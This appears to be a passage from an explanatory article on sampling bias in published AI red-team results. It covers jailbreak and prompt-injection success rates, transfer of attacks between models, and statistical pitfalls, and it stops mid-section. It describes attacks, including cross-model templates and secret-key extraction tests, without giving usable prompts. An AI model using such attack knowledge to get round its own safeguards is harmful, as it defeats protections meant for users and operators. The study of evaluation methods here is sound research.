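# Sampling bias in reported evaluation and red-team results across AI models

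## What a red-team result records and what shared vulnerability means

Sampling bias in red-team results is a systematic difference between the pairs of AI model and attack that researchers tested and reported and the pairs that people draw conclusions about. It arises because researchers attack some models far more often than others in published studies. This can make two frequently attacked models look alike because their records happen to include the same attacks, and it can hide a weakness that two rarely attacked models share.

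Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weak points before someone hostile does. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, notes that model developers do much of this work. Academic groups, government institutes and members of the public in prize competitions do it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as a measure to keep an AI system from causing harm, and a vulnerability as a weakness that a malicious actor could exploit. A vulnerability is therefore a lasting property of a system, but a red team records only individual events, each consisting of an input, the system's response on that occasion, and someone's judgment of whether the response was a success or a failure.

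The taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompt with which a user tries to get around the restrictions on a model's output, for instance to obtain help that the model would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection adds instructions that compete with those of the application's designer. The user may type them directly, or a third party may plant them in a web page or an email that the model will read later. NIST calls the second case an indirect prompt injection, and the victim is often the user. For statistical purposes, jailbreaks and prompt injections are both attacks, meaning single inputs (or templates that take different requests) intended to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent.

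A judge, as the literature calls it, then decides whether the attack worked. It may be a person, a second language model with grading instructions, or a crude rule, such as one that counts any response without the words "I am sorry" as a success. Lin and colleagues found all three in use. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

The same attacks can produce very different success rates, depending on what is counted. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan AI ran a month-long public competition, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated deployments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' own account, reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, or roughly 3.4%. The organisers prefer to count successes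 per user session, which gives an average of 12.7%. Measured by the share of target behaviours that attackers elicited at least once, the rate is 100% for every model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because researchers usually count goals reached (a goal is one harmful request) rather than attacks that worked. They examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The higher-scoring method drew 392 responses for each request and needed only one to succeed, while the other drew one response per request. A request that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap may have little to do with which method is better. Judges also make errors, and these can differ from model to model.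 In a worked example from the same paper, two systems that truly break half the time are measured at 46% and 60%, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

None of this matters to a red team that only wants to know whether a weakness exists, because one genuine success shows that it does. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as a sort of existence proof, but they object to ranking models by their attack success rates. A failed attack shows only that it did not work this time, for these attackers. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

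### A small results table

Suppose a research group has four attacks and three models, and has had time to test nine of the twelve combinations. In the invented results below, "broke" means the judge counted the attack as a success, "held" means the judge did not, and a dash means nobody tried that combination.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | broke | broke | broke | 3 of 3 |
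| Attack 2 | broke | broke | held | 2 of 3 |
| Attack 3 | held | – | broke | 1 of 2 |
| Attack 4 | held | – | – | 0 of 1 |
| Column average | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | |

A paper built on this table would probably report the column averages first and rank the models by them. Model A breaks on 50% of the attacks it faced, Model C on 67% and Model B on 100%. The researchers hope that these averages reflect the model-level effect, which is how easily each model breaks over all attacks, including those they did not run. The row averages are used in the same way to estimate how strong each attack is. Attack 1 looks strong and Attack 4 looks weak, though Attack 4's average comes from only one cell.

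The table also shows the overlap between columns. Models A and B were tested on two of the same attacks, and both attacks succeeded against both models. Models A and C were tested on three of the same attacks, and one succeeded against both. Models A and B therefore appear to have very similar vulnerabilities, while Model C appears different.

Models A and C each broke on two of the three attacks they both faced, so they are equally robust on those attacks. But Model A broke on Attacks 1 and 2, and Model C on Attacks 1 and 3. Their vulnerability profiles (the outcomes for each attack, read down the column) therefore differ, even though their averages on the shared attacks are the same. The bottom row shows 50% for Model A and 67% for Model C only because Model A also faced Attack 4. Uneven testing can distort averages more than it does here.

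### Four explanations of an overlap

Two models may break on the same attack simply because it works on nearly every model. Attack 1 broke all three models, so its success on both A and B is not evidence of any special similarity between them. Such attacks also exist in practice. In the Gray Swan competition, variants of one common strategy broke every model on every behaviour. The organisers also describe a single template that needed only minor changes from task to task. It worked on 58%, 50% and 45% of the behaviours they tried on three of Google's Gemini models, and on 33% for one model each from Cohere and Meta.

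An ordinary attack may also break two models because both are weak in general. Suppose two models each break on 90 of the same 100 attacks. Each holds against only ten, so at least 80 attacks must break both. An 80% overlap is therefore the smallest possible in this case, and isn't evidence that the models are related.

Suppose two models each break on 50 of the same 100 equally strong attacks. If nothing connects them, we would expect about 25 breaks in common. If they have 45 in common, they break on the same attacks more often than their general weakness would explain. In the strict sense, two models have a shared vulnerability when they break on the same attacks more than their model-level effects and the strength of the attacks predict. This definition applies whatever the cause, which could be a common developer, base model or training recipe, so two models from unrelated companies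 could also qualify. Real attacks differ in strength, which raises the expected overlap above 25 even for unconnected models, and estimating the increase requires a statistical model.

The fourth possibility is that the two models look alike only because of which tests were run. In the table, Model B faced only the two attacks that had already broken Model A, as happens when researchers find an attack that works and try it on the next model. The nine results in the table fit two outcomes of the missing tests equally well. Model B might hold on Attacks 3 and 4, in which case it would match Model A on all four attacks and the similarity would have survived a fair test. It might instead break on both, and so on all four attacks. It would then match Model A on only two of them, and the apparent similarity would have come from the choice of tests.

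In real data, more than one of these explanations usually applies. The Gray Swan organisers tested transfer by taking attacks that had worked on one model, running them on the others, and charting the success rate for each pair of source and target. Related models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, showed what the organisers call similar vulnerability patterns. They read the high transfer overall as a sign of shared vulnerabilities and of "a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems". But they also report that attacks found on the more robust models worked widely on other models, which fits the strong-attack explanation, and that the less robust models broke under attacks from many sources, which fits the weak-model explanation. A high rate for one pair is therefore weak evidence that the two models are especially alike until someone compares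 it with how well the source's attacks transfer in general and how easily the target breaks in general. The chart also includes only attacks that had already succeeded on at least one model. Related models may well share vulnerabilities, but the chart alone cannot establish that.

The testing schedule can affect a model's reported results. In the same competition, OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. They do not explain why, but presumably people who had spent weeks practising on other models already had attacks that worked.

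### Independent and related observations

How much separate evidence a table contains depends on whether its observations are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one does not help to predict another. A poll of a thousand people from fifty large families provides less separate evidence than a poll of a thousand strangers, because relatives tend to agree. A pollster who treats their answers as independent will be far too sure of the result.

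Many red-team results are related to one another. Milička (2024) points out in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that repeated runs of one prompt are not independent trials, since they all draw on the same distribution of responses. Ten runs of Attack 2 on Model A show how reliably Attack 2 breaks Model A, but they are nearly useless for predicting what Attack 3 will do. Separately recorded attacks can also be related. The Gray Swan organisers compared the wording of successful attacks and found clusters of near-identical text aimed at different behaviours, so a table with a hundred rows may hold only a few dozen distinct ideas, or fewer.

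The columns are related too. Milička writes that language models are not independent of one another, because developers train them on similar collections of web text and sometimes on the output of older models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on ordinary test questions, using public benchmark results. Two Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one is the base of the other. More surprisingly, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of their common errors. These results show that models from different companies are not necessarily independent, but the percentages describe wrong answers to test questions, not successful attacks, and can't be assumed to hold for red teaming.

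If an attack breaks ten models, that is weaker evidence that it works on language models in general than ten independent confirmations would be, because the models are related. Anyone making the general claim has to correct for this relatedness, but it is what researchers studying shared vulnerability want to measure.

### Who needs the distinction

When the same attack breaks two models, their developers have to decide what to repair. If the attack breaks every model, the fault probably lies in something common to current safeguards, so patching one model won't fix it, and safety training needs to improve across the board. If the two models share a weakness that others lack, developers can look for the cause in the base model or training data the two have in common. They also have reason to try any new attack that works on one model against the other straight away. If the overlap may come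 from missing tests, the easiest next step is to run them.

Auditors have limited budgets, so they want to know when results on one model can replace tests on another. Shared vulnerability would justify some of these substitutions. But an auditor who took the overlap in the table at face value might assume that Model B resists Attacks 3 and 4 because Model A did, and then certify Model B even though nobody had tested it on those attacks.

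Shared vulnerability matters most clearly to an operator who uses several models to back each other up, such as by having a second model check the output of the first. If each model fails on one attack in ten and the failures are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If both fail on the same attacks, one in ten gets past both and the second model adds no protection. NIST raises this concern about the detection systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, whose failures may be correlated with those of the model they monitor. The overlap hurts the operator whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If an attack works on every model, replacing the second model will not help. If both models are weak, a more robust one will help. If the two are specifically alike, the operator may do better with a model of different lineage, even one that is no more robust on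 average. Choosing the two most capable models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that the errors of more accurate models coincided most.

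## Which models get tested, and why

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often each AI model is a target in the jailbreak literature. The closest substitute is *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review that compares 28 jailbreak benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and criticizes many benchmarks for evaluating only a small set of models. Of the 28, nine cover models of different sizes, 13 cover different versions, and 14 cover neither. Coverage is evidently narrow, but these figures don't show which models researchers test most.

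A ranking of models by how often they are tested has to come from a related literature, in which researchers give language models survey questions and similar tests. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 67 of these works, mostly from 2022 to mid-2024, and found 37 different models. GPT-3.5 appeared 30 times, GPT-3 22 times, GPT-4 21 times, Llama-2 17 times and Mistral 9 times. Others, such as Codex and MPT, appeared once. The number of distinct systems was higher than 37, because the review counted all sizes of Llama-2 as one model and did the same for other model types. One of the 67 works did not name its models.

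*Large Language Models in Computer Science Education* (2024), a review of research on teaching programming, found a similar pattern. Most of the studies used ChatGPT, usually running GPT-3.5, while 26 other models appeared only once each.

These rankings don't carry over directly to red teaming. Opinion researchers only need a model that answers questions, but some attack methods need access to a model's internal workings. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, therefore probably appear in a larger share of jailbreak papers than of opinion studies. The count also ends in 2024, so it is a poor guide to which models would top the rankings today. Both fields probably concentrate on a few familiar names, since several of the causes are the same.

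### Why the same models recur

A researcher with a new attack has to show that it improves on the old ones, and the easiest way is to run it on the models that earlier papers used. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, reported results on Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* (2024) used the benchmark to evaluate a new attack on the same four models. In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine attacks and seven defences on Llama-2-7b, Vicuna-7b and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They say they chose these models because security researchers already used them widely. Their version of Vicuna is a retrained Llama-2, so two of the three models are closely related.

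Researchers can keep testing models out of habit after those models have lost their importance. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (January 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues still used Llama-7B, Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as targets, and they gave no reason for the choice when describing their set-up. Price is unlikely to be the only reason, because they used the newer GPT-5-mini as a judge and praised its low cost. It is more likely that they wanted results they could compare with earlier work.

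Efforts to standardise the field can repeat earlier papers' choices of which models to test. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable code, and used it to reproduce 30 attacks. They included only papers that reported results on one of two standard sets of harmful requests. When a paper gave results for several models, they reproduced the result for the most recent GPT model. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, five of them from OpenAI and none from Google. Their system used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to plan the code, so they evidently had access to a Google model and had some other reason for not testing it. *JailMeter* (2026) re-evaluates 11 attack methods on 12 models, all from the Llama or GPT series.

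Researchers leave some models out because testing them is too expensive. Xu, Liu and colleagues omitted GPT-4 because their preliminary tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo had already taken 79,314 queries, and GPT-4 cost one cent per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge for text). If we assume an average of 1,000 tokens per query, the same number of queries would have cost about $800 on GPT-4. Even a fairly modest cost can therefore keep a leading model out of an academic comparison. The cost also grows with the number of attempts, so the most thorough methods are the hardest to run on expensive models.

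In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) studied how the chance of a successful jailbreak grows as an attacker keeps retrying with random variations. For two of his models, the main experiment used 400 harmful requests, 100 variations of each and 300 responses to each variation, or 12 million responses per model. All five models he tested were open-weight and had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. He writes that repeating the work on frontier models was beyond his computing capacity and against the terms of service of proprietary models.

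Many published papers attack closed models despite the terms of service, but those terms probably deter cautious researchers more than bold ones. If so, the results for closed and open models come from somewhat different groups of researchers, who may prefer different attacks. No study cited here measures this.

Outsiders cannot run some attacks on closed models, even with unlimited money and permission to try. Of the 34 attack methods that Xu, Hu and colleagues list, six need full access to the model's internals. Outsiders can only develop such an attack on an open-weight model and then see whether it works on the closed one. *JailbreakBench* did this with GCG, a method that uses internal signals from the model to search for effective text, by running the search on Vicuna and trying the results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GCG's success rate on GPT-4 was 4%, but those attacks were made for Vicuna,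 and nobody outside OpenAI can say how well GCG would work if run directly on GPT-4.

Convenience also leads researchers to test open-weight models. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) takes GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as its main target, partly because the model's documentation emphasises running it locally. To check whether the findings were specific to that model, the researchers added smaller tests on Llama-2-13B and Claude-2. Both date from 2023, so the check provides little evidence about whether the findings extend to other models of 2025.

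Developers also limit access by retiring models. *AJF* (2025) compares a new attack with several older ones, but the version of GPT-4 on which other researchers had tested the older attacks was no longer available, so the paper uses GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 instead. Once a closed model is retired, nobody outside the company can run the missing tests, and its record stays uneven. By contrast, anyone who still has the files can run Llama-2, which may be one reason why open models from 2023 keep appearing in papers from 2026.

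Public interest is harder to document as a motive in red teaming, perhaps because it seems too obvious to state. The review of programming education states it most clearly, attributing ChatGPT's lead to its popularity with students and the preference for GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 to cost. Popularity can also change the model under test. *JailbreakBench* includes the most popular jailbreak template of the time, which worked on Vicuna but failed on every request with Llama-2 and both GPT models. *JailbreakBench* suggests that OpenAI had probably patched the template because so many people knew it. A popular model may therefore attract more attacks and more fixes, so an old report of a successful attack may describe a weakness that no longer exists.

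### The newest models

Together, these causes make published target lists lag behind the models people use. Xu, Hu and colleagues published their review in 2026, but the ten models in their own experiments date from 2023 to 2025. The most recent target in *Jailbreak Foundry* is GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026), an August paper on automated prompt injection, tests more recent models. Its nine targets, which it describes as state-of-the-art, include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude and GPT models were about nine months old by then, and the Gemini model was older. The list also includes GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models therefore enter the literature, but late and alongside much older ones. A few papers cannot establish how long the usual delay is, but they suggest that anyone judging a closed model in its first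 months will often depend on its developer's own tests.

When direct results are missing, researchers may generalise from other models. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, checked 72 papers for nine common errors. The papers dated from 2023 and 2024 and came from eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Two reviewers read each paper. They found that 34 papers (47%) extended, or probably extended, findings from particular models to other models or whole classes of models without enough evidence. Evertz and colleagues are especially critical of inferences from small open models to large proprietary ones, which researchers limited by price and access will be most tempted to make.

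### Results that never reach print

Models are sometimes dropped after testing has begun. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests fewer models against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. In preliminary runs, some models often timed out or gave no response to long, complex jailbreak prompts, so the researchers kept only the models that ran reliably. They did this to make the comparison fair, which is a defensible reason. But it excluded models because of how they behaved under attack, and readers who see only the final results cannot tell whether the excluded models were safer or weaker than the rest.

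The remaining models also had this problem. For each of the five models in the published results, between 18 and 31 of the 73 prompts timed out. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had the most timeouts. Attacks succeeded on 7 prompts, which is 17% of the 42 it completed and 10% of all 73. Both percentages are correct, but if the prompts that timed out were mostly the long ones, both leave out much the same kind of attack.

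Failed attacks are a larger unknown. A paper that introduces an attack needs successes to be worth publishing, so an attack that fails on every model will probably go unpublished. If an attack works on three models and fails on a fourth, the paper may leave out the fourth. Success is also easier to show on older models. *JailMeter* finds that success rates generally fall on newer models, most clearly within a model family. Researchers therefore have reasons to report results selectively, but this is an inference from incentives, and none of the studies cited here counts the unpublished failures.

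Reproducing published attacks cannot show which cells researchers left out, but it can test the ones they published. Fang and colleagues found that their reproduced success rates differed from the published rates by an average of only 0.26 percentage points, though individual differences ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points in either direction. The average slightly overstates the agreement because the system tried again to repair reproductions that fell more than 10 points short, but not those that came out too high. Even so, the reproductions are reassuring about the published cells.

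The largest gap in the public record may be the results that developers don't disclose. Developers do much of the red teaming, can test a model before outsiders have access to it, and decide which results to release. Readers therefore can't tell from the public record whether a model with few published attacks was tested a little or a lot. Published results can also be distorted, since some papers report only an attack's best configuration, and competitions can spread their effort unevenly even when they record every attempt.

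### Results without an identifiable model

A published result is of limited use if nobody can tell which model produced it. A name such as "GPT-4" covers a series of dated versions, called snapshots. Developers update their models to improve them or harden them against attack, often without changing the name. Open-weight models have a similar problem because people run them at different levels of quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory.

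Evertz and colleagues found this to be the most common of the nine errors they studied. Of the 72 papers, 53 (74%) did not give enough detail to identify the exact model, and nine more had the problem in part of their work. None of these papers discussed it. The 74% is not a rate for red-team research, because only 38 of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models themselves. The other 34 use the models for tasks such as finding bugs. Still, at least 19 of the 38, or half, must have the problem, because the other papers can account for at most 34 of the 53.

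To find out whether the missing details matter, Evertz and colleagues first repeated a published hate-speech detection experiment whose paper specified only "GPT-4". They tried three OpenAI snapshots. The June 2023 snapshot detected 82% of the hateful posts, the January 2024 snapshot detected 41%, and an April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 detected 62%. Someone trying to reproduce the original result could get any of these, depending on which snapshot they chose.

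In their second experiment, they gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, spread evenly over 16 types of attack. Robustness differed noticeably between snapshots of the same OpenAI model. Among the open-weight models, the most heavily quantised versions appeared more vulnerable, and the software used to run a model also made a difference. The experiment covered only one task and one kind of secret, and the sizes of the differences may not carry over to other attacks. It still shows that two results under the same model name may belong in separate columns of a results table.

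Some authors identify the snapshot they tested. Xu, Liu and colleagues specify GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, where the number identifies the snapshot, but *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* lists only "GPT-3.5-Turbo" among its targets. Anyone combining the two papers' results would have to guess whether they tested the same system. That guess is risky because GPT-3.5 Turbo varied more between snapshots than any other OpenAI model in the secret-key experiment. Ma and colleagues also found the name GPT-3.5 more often than any other in their 67 works, so a model that looks unusually well studied may really be several models, each studied much less.

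## How uneven testing creates apparent patterns

If researchers attack one model ten times as often as another, the published results can show a similarity that doesn't exist or hide one that does. This can happen in at least five ways. The worked examples below use simple arithmetic, with invented models and attacks, to show roughly how large each effect can be. Their counts are averages over many imagined repetitions, so some are not whole numbers.

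### Counting shared breaks

Suppose there are 100 attacks and three models, and each model would break on 40 of the attacks if tested on all of them. The three sets of 40 are unrelated, so no two models have a shared vulnerability. Researchers have run all 100 attacks on Model A, a random 80 on Model B and a random 10 on Model C.

If every attack were tested on every model, any two of these models would both break on about 16 attacks, since 40% of 40% is 16%. But published results can only show an overlap on attacks that were tested on both models. Models A and B were both tested on 80 attacks, so we expect 0.16 × 80 = 12.8 known shared breaks. Models A and C were both tested on only ten, so we expect 1.6. Anyone who counts overlaps will conclude that A is eight times as similar to B as to C, when the difference comes entirely from testing effort.

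Dividing the number of attacks that broke both models in a pair by the number that both faced removes the difference between the pairs. The rate is 12.8 out of 80 for one pair and 1.6 out of 10 for the other. Both equal 0.16, which is what we would expect if each model breaks 40% of the time, independently of the other.

The Jaccard index, a standard measure of how similar two sets are, does not correct for uneven testing. It divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one of them. Here the items are known breaks, so the index ignores which attacks each model faced. Model A has 40 known breaks and Model B has 32, with 12.8 in common, so 59.2 attacks have broken at least one of them and the index is about 0.22. Model C has only four known breaks and shares 1.6 with Model A, so their index is 1.6 divided by 42.4, or about 0.04. The A–B pair still looks almost six times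 as similar as the A–C pair. If we calculate the index only on attacks that both models in a pair faced, it is 0.25 for both pairs.

The correction makes the comparison fair on average, but the A–C figure still depends on just ten attacks. About one time in six, a sample of that size would include no attack that broke both models.

Biologists have the same difficulty with records of which viruses infect which mammals. The number of publications about a species is typically the strongest predictor of how many viruses it is known to carry, according to *Network embedding unveils the hidden interactions in the mammalian virome*. In *Predicting the global mammalian viral sharing network using phylogeography*, Albery, Eskew and colleagues (2020) modelled which pairs of 591 wild species share a virus. Their model accounted for 44.8% of the variation in sharing. About half of that came from which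 species were in the pair, and the rest from how closely related they were and how much their ranges overlapped.

Albery and colleagues attribute the species half to uneven sampling and concentration on particular hosts. That is probably too strong, because some species really do carry more viruses, and the same term in their model also absorbs that difference. Red-team data have the same problem, since a model that appears in many overlaps may be weak or just heavily tested.

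### Broken at least once

Some reports record only whether a model has ever broken on a particular request or behaviour. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If attempts are independent, a model that breaks on 1% of them has about a 10% chance of at least one recorded break after 10 attempts and a 63% chance after 100, though it is equally robust in both cases. A model that breaks on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of a recorded break after 10, so it can easily have a cleaner record than the stronger model that faced 100.

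The same effect creates false similarities. In another constructed example, two unrelated models each have a 1% chance of breaking per attempt on each of 50 harmful behaviours. If attackers make 100 attempts per behaviour on both models, we expect both to break on 20 of the same behaviours. If one model gets 100 attempts per behaviour and the other gets ten, we expect three shared behaviours, and if both get ten, we expect fewer than one. The number of weaknesses the models appear to share changes with the amount of testing, even though their chance of breaking per attempt is the same in every case.

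The share of requests that succeed at least once over repeated tries also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by sampling repeated responses to 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 models under 49 settings. The average success rate of a single try stayed at about 20% except at the settings with the most randomness. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

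Suppose 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do. A single try then succeeds 20% of the time on average, and 20% of the requests work at least once, no matter how many tries each gets. If every request instead works 20% of the time, the single-try average is the same, but almost every request will work at least once in 49 tries. Readers therefore can't convert an at-least-once rate alone into a success rate per attempt, even if they know the number of attempts.

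A record of "never broken" has the opposite problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. A model that breaks on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a break, so 299 clean results are fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. Ruling out rarer failures takes far more tests. A model that breaks on one prompt in a thousand would get through 520 prompts without a break about 59% of the time. Kaur finds that 520 clean results multiply the odds of this break rate, relative to a rate half as high, by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence.

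These calculations assume roughly independent prompts, so they overstate the evidence when many of the attacks are nearly identical. The evidence is even weaker for a rarely tested model, because a model that breaks on one attempt in twenty would still show no failures in ten attempts about 60% of the time.

A single break can also be evidence of a lower break rate. Kaur points out that exactly one break in 520 prompts favours a break rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five breaks. A table that records only whether a model broke would put this model in the same category as one that breaks every time.

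Rankings based on such records can change quickly when testing effort changes. *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort* examines 6,571 records from 1930 to 2018, each of a virus found in a mammal species. Researchers were still finding new viruses at a constant or increasing rate, even in heavily studied species. After they began to study bats more intensively in the early 2000s, the ranking of bat species by number of known viruses changed rapidly. A ranking of AI models by number of known weaknesses could change in the same way after one large competition, even if the models stayed the same.

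### Following up successes

Researchers naturally try an attack on a second model if it worked on the first, but they may not bother if it failed. This leaves gaps in testing that depend on earlier results, unlike the random gaps in the first example.

Suppose half of 100 attacks are strong, with a 70% chance of breaking any model, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. Models A and B are equally robust, and each would break on 40 of the 100 on average. Among attacks of the same strength, the result on A doesn't help predict the result on B, so the models have no special similarity.

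Suppose a researcher runs 100 attacks on Model A, 50 strong and 50 weak, and 35 of the strong ones and five of the weak ones succeed. The researcher then runs only those 40 on Model B, where strong attacks succeed 70% of the time and weak ones 10%. On average, 24.5 of the strong attacks and 0.5 of the weak ones succeed, for a total of 25. The published attack success rate for Model B is therefore 62.5%, but it would have been 40% if the researcher had run all 100 attacks.

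Model B also looks very similar to Model A, since every attack known to break B also broke A. In this case, dividing by the number of attacks both models faced doesn't correct the problem, because it gives a shared-break rate of 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, when a full test would give 25 out of 100.

Of the 60 attacks that failed on Model A, 15 are strong and 45 are weak. Running all 60 on Model B would reveal the problem, because about 15 of them, or 25%, would succeed. Adding these to the original 25 gives the correct total of 40. The researcher could correct the total even with a small random sample of the failed attacks, by counting each sampled result several times to represent the attacks left out.

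The gap between 62.5% and 25% can be explained by the fact that the attacks that worked on A were mostly strong ones. Any other model with the same 70% and 10% rates would show the same gap, so it doesn't establish that A and B have a shared vulnerability. Even with complete testing, A and B would both break on 25 attacks, rather than the 16 expected from their average rates alone, because the strong attacks tend to break both.

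The bias grows when researchers repeat the process. Suppose the researcher takes the 25 attacks that broke both A and B and runs them on a third model with the same true success rate of 40%. Almost all of these attacks are strong, so about 69% succeed. The three models have published success rates of 40%, 62.5% and 69% only because the researcher tested them in that order. A similar effect may explain the Gray Swan organisers' warning about o3, which joined their competition late.

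Real transfer tests show an increase in the same direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When the organisers reran a selection of attacks that had already broken at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers say they expected this increase because of how they chose the attacks, and warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the apparent transfer.

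The virus records have a related bias. Albery and colleagues note that when researchers find a virus in one species, it is logical for them to look next at close relatives living nearby. This makes viruses shared between relatives more likely to be recorded than viruses shared between distant species. Red teamers would create the same bias if they found an attack on one version of a model and then tried it mainly on other versions from the same developer. The results would show more shared vulnerabilities among related models, even if the attack worked just as well on all the others.

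Following up successes is only one way that test difficulty can come to depend on which model is tested. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) simulated the general problem with eight security products and six types of attack, leaving a third of the combinations untested. One mediocre product faced only easy attacks, while the best product faced mainly hard ones. Ranking the products by their average results gave an order that had a correlation of 0.81 with their true order, where 1 means the two are identical. The third-best product came first, and the second-best came fifth. In a separate simulation, where every language model took every test, the ranking matched the true order exactly.

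Kang attributes the errors to the share of missing tests and the spread in difficulty, but systematic differences in which attacks each simulated product faced matter at least as much. Random gaps would make the averages less precise without favouring any product. The simulation therefore shows how much these differences can distort the averages, but not how often they occur in real red-team data.

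### Building attacks on one model

Many automated methods develop an attack by trying variations on one model, the source model, and keeping what works. Researchers then test the finished attack on other models. This process favours attacks that suit the source model. If closely related models share its weaknesses, they will look fragile, while more distantly related models will look robust.

Suppose Models P and Q belong to one family and Model R to another. Half of all possible attacks suit the first family, and each of these has a 70% chance of breaking P, the same chance of breaking Q, and a 10% chance of breaking R. The other half suit the second family, and each has a 10% chance of breaking P, the same chance of breaking Q, and a 70% chance of breaking R. All three models break on 40% of attacks overall, so they are equally robust.

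A researcher uses Model P as the source and keeps only the attacks that break it. Of these, 87.5% suit the first family. The attacks then succeed 62.5% of the time on Model Q but only 17.5% of the time on Model R. A paper reporting these figures would probably describe R as much safer than Q. If the researcher had started with R instead, the attacks that broke it would succeed only 17.5% of the time on P and Q, and the conclusion would be reversed.

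Model Q's 62.5% matches Model B's in the follow-up example, although Q shares weaknesses with its source and B does not. Testing an unrelated model can distinguish the two cases. In the follow-up example, any third model with the same rates would also have broken on 62.5% of the selected attacks, but here Model R breaks on 17.5%. The comparison only works if the unrelated model is about as robust overall as Q, which testers have to establish with attacks from other sources.

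Ordinary language tests provide direct evidence of this effect. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used one language model at a time to filter the easy questions out of four test sets, then tested 18 models on the questions that remained. Nearly every model scored lower on the filtered sets, especially models built on the same base as the filter. Those models typically fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models.

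Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in questions people wrote by hand to defeat a particular model. In the later rounds of one such dataset, most models scored about as well as random guessing, but the targeted model scored clearly worse. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about hand-written questions because few such datasets existed. Their study covered wrong answers rather than safety failures.

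Some evidence suggests that the mechanism applies to jailbreaks too. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open-weight models from three families. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether harmless prompts that were close together in one model's internal representations were also close together in the other's. When two models were very similar by this measure, an attack's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would succeed on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The attack prompts came from a fixed public collection, so the result concerns similarity between models, and the bias from a particular source would be additional.

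*JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks built on one Qwen model transferred best to another Qwen model and much less well to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its experiments do not isolate the cause. Claude may resist most attacks regardless of their source, attacks built on a Qwen model may be poorly suited to it, or both may be true. The *JailbreakBench* result for GCG on GPT-4 is ambiguous in the same way.

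Using several source models reduces the bias only if the models are different enough. For instance, attacks that work on both Llama-2 and its close relative Vicuna may still work better on that model family than on others.

### Choosing the best attacks from noisy scores

Language models usually give different responses to the same prompt, so an attack can score well by luck. If a researcher picks the attacks with the highest scores, the selection will include too many lucky ones. The selected attacks' scores on the source model will then be higher than their true success rates.

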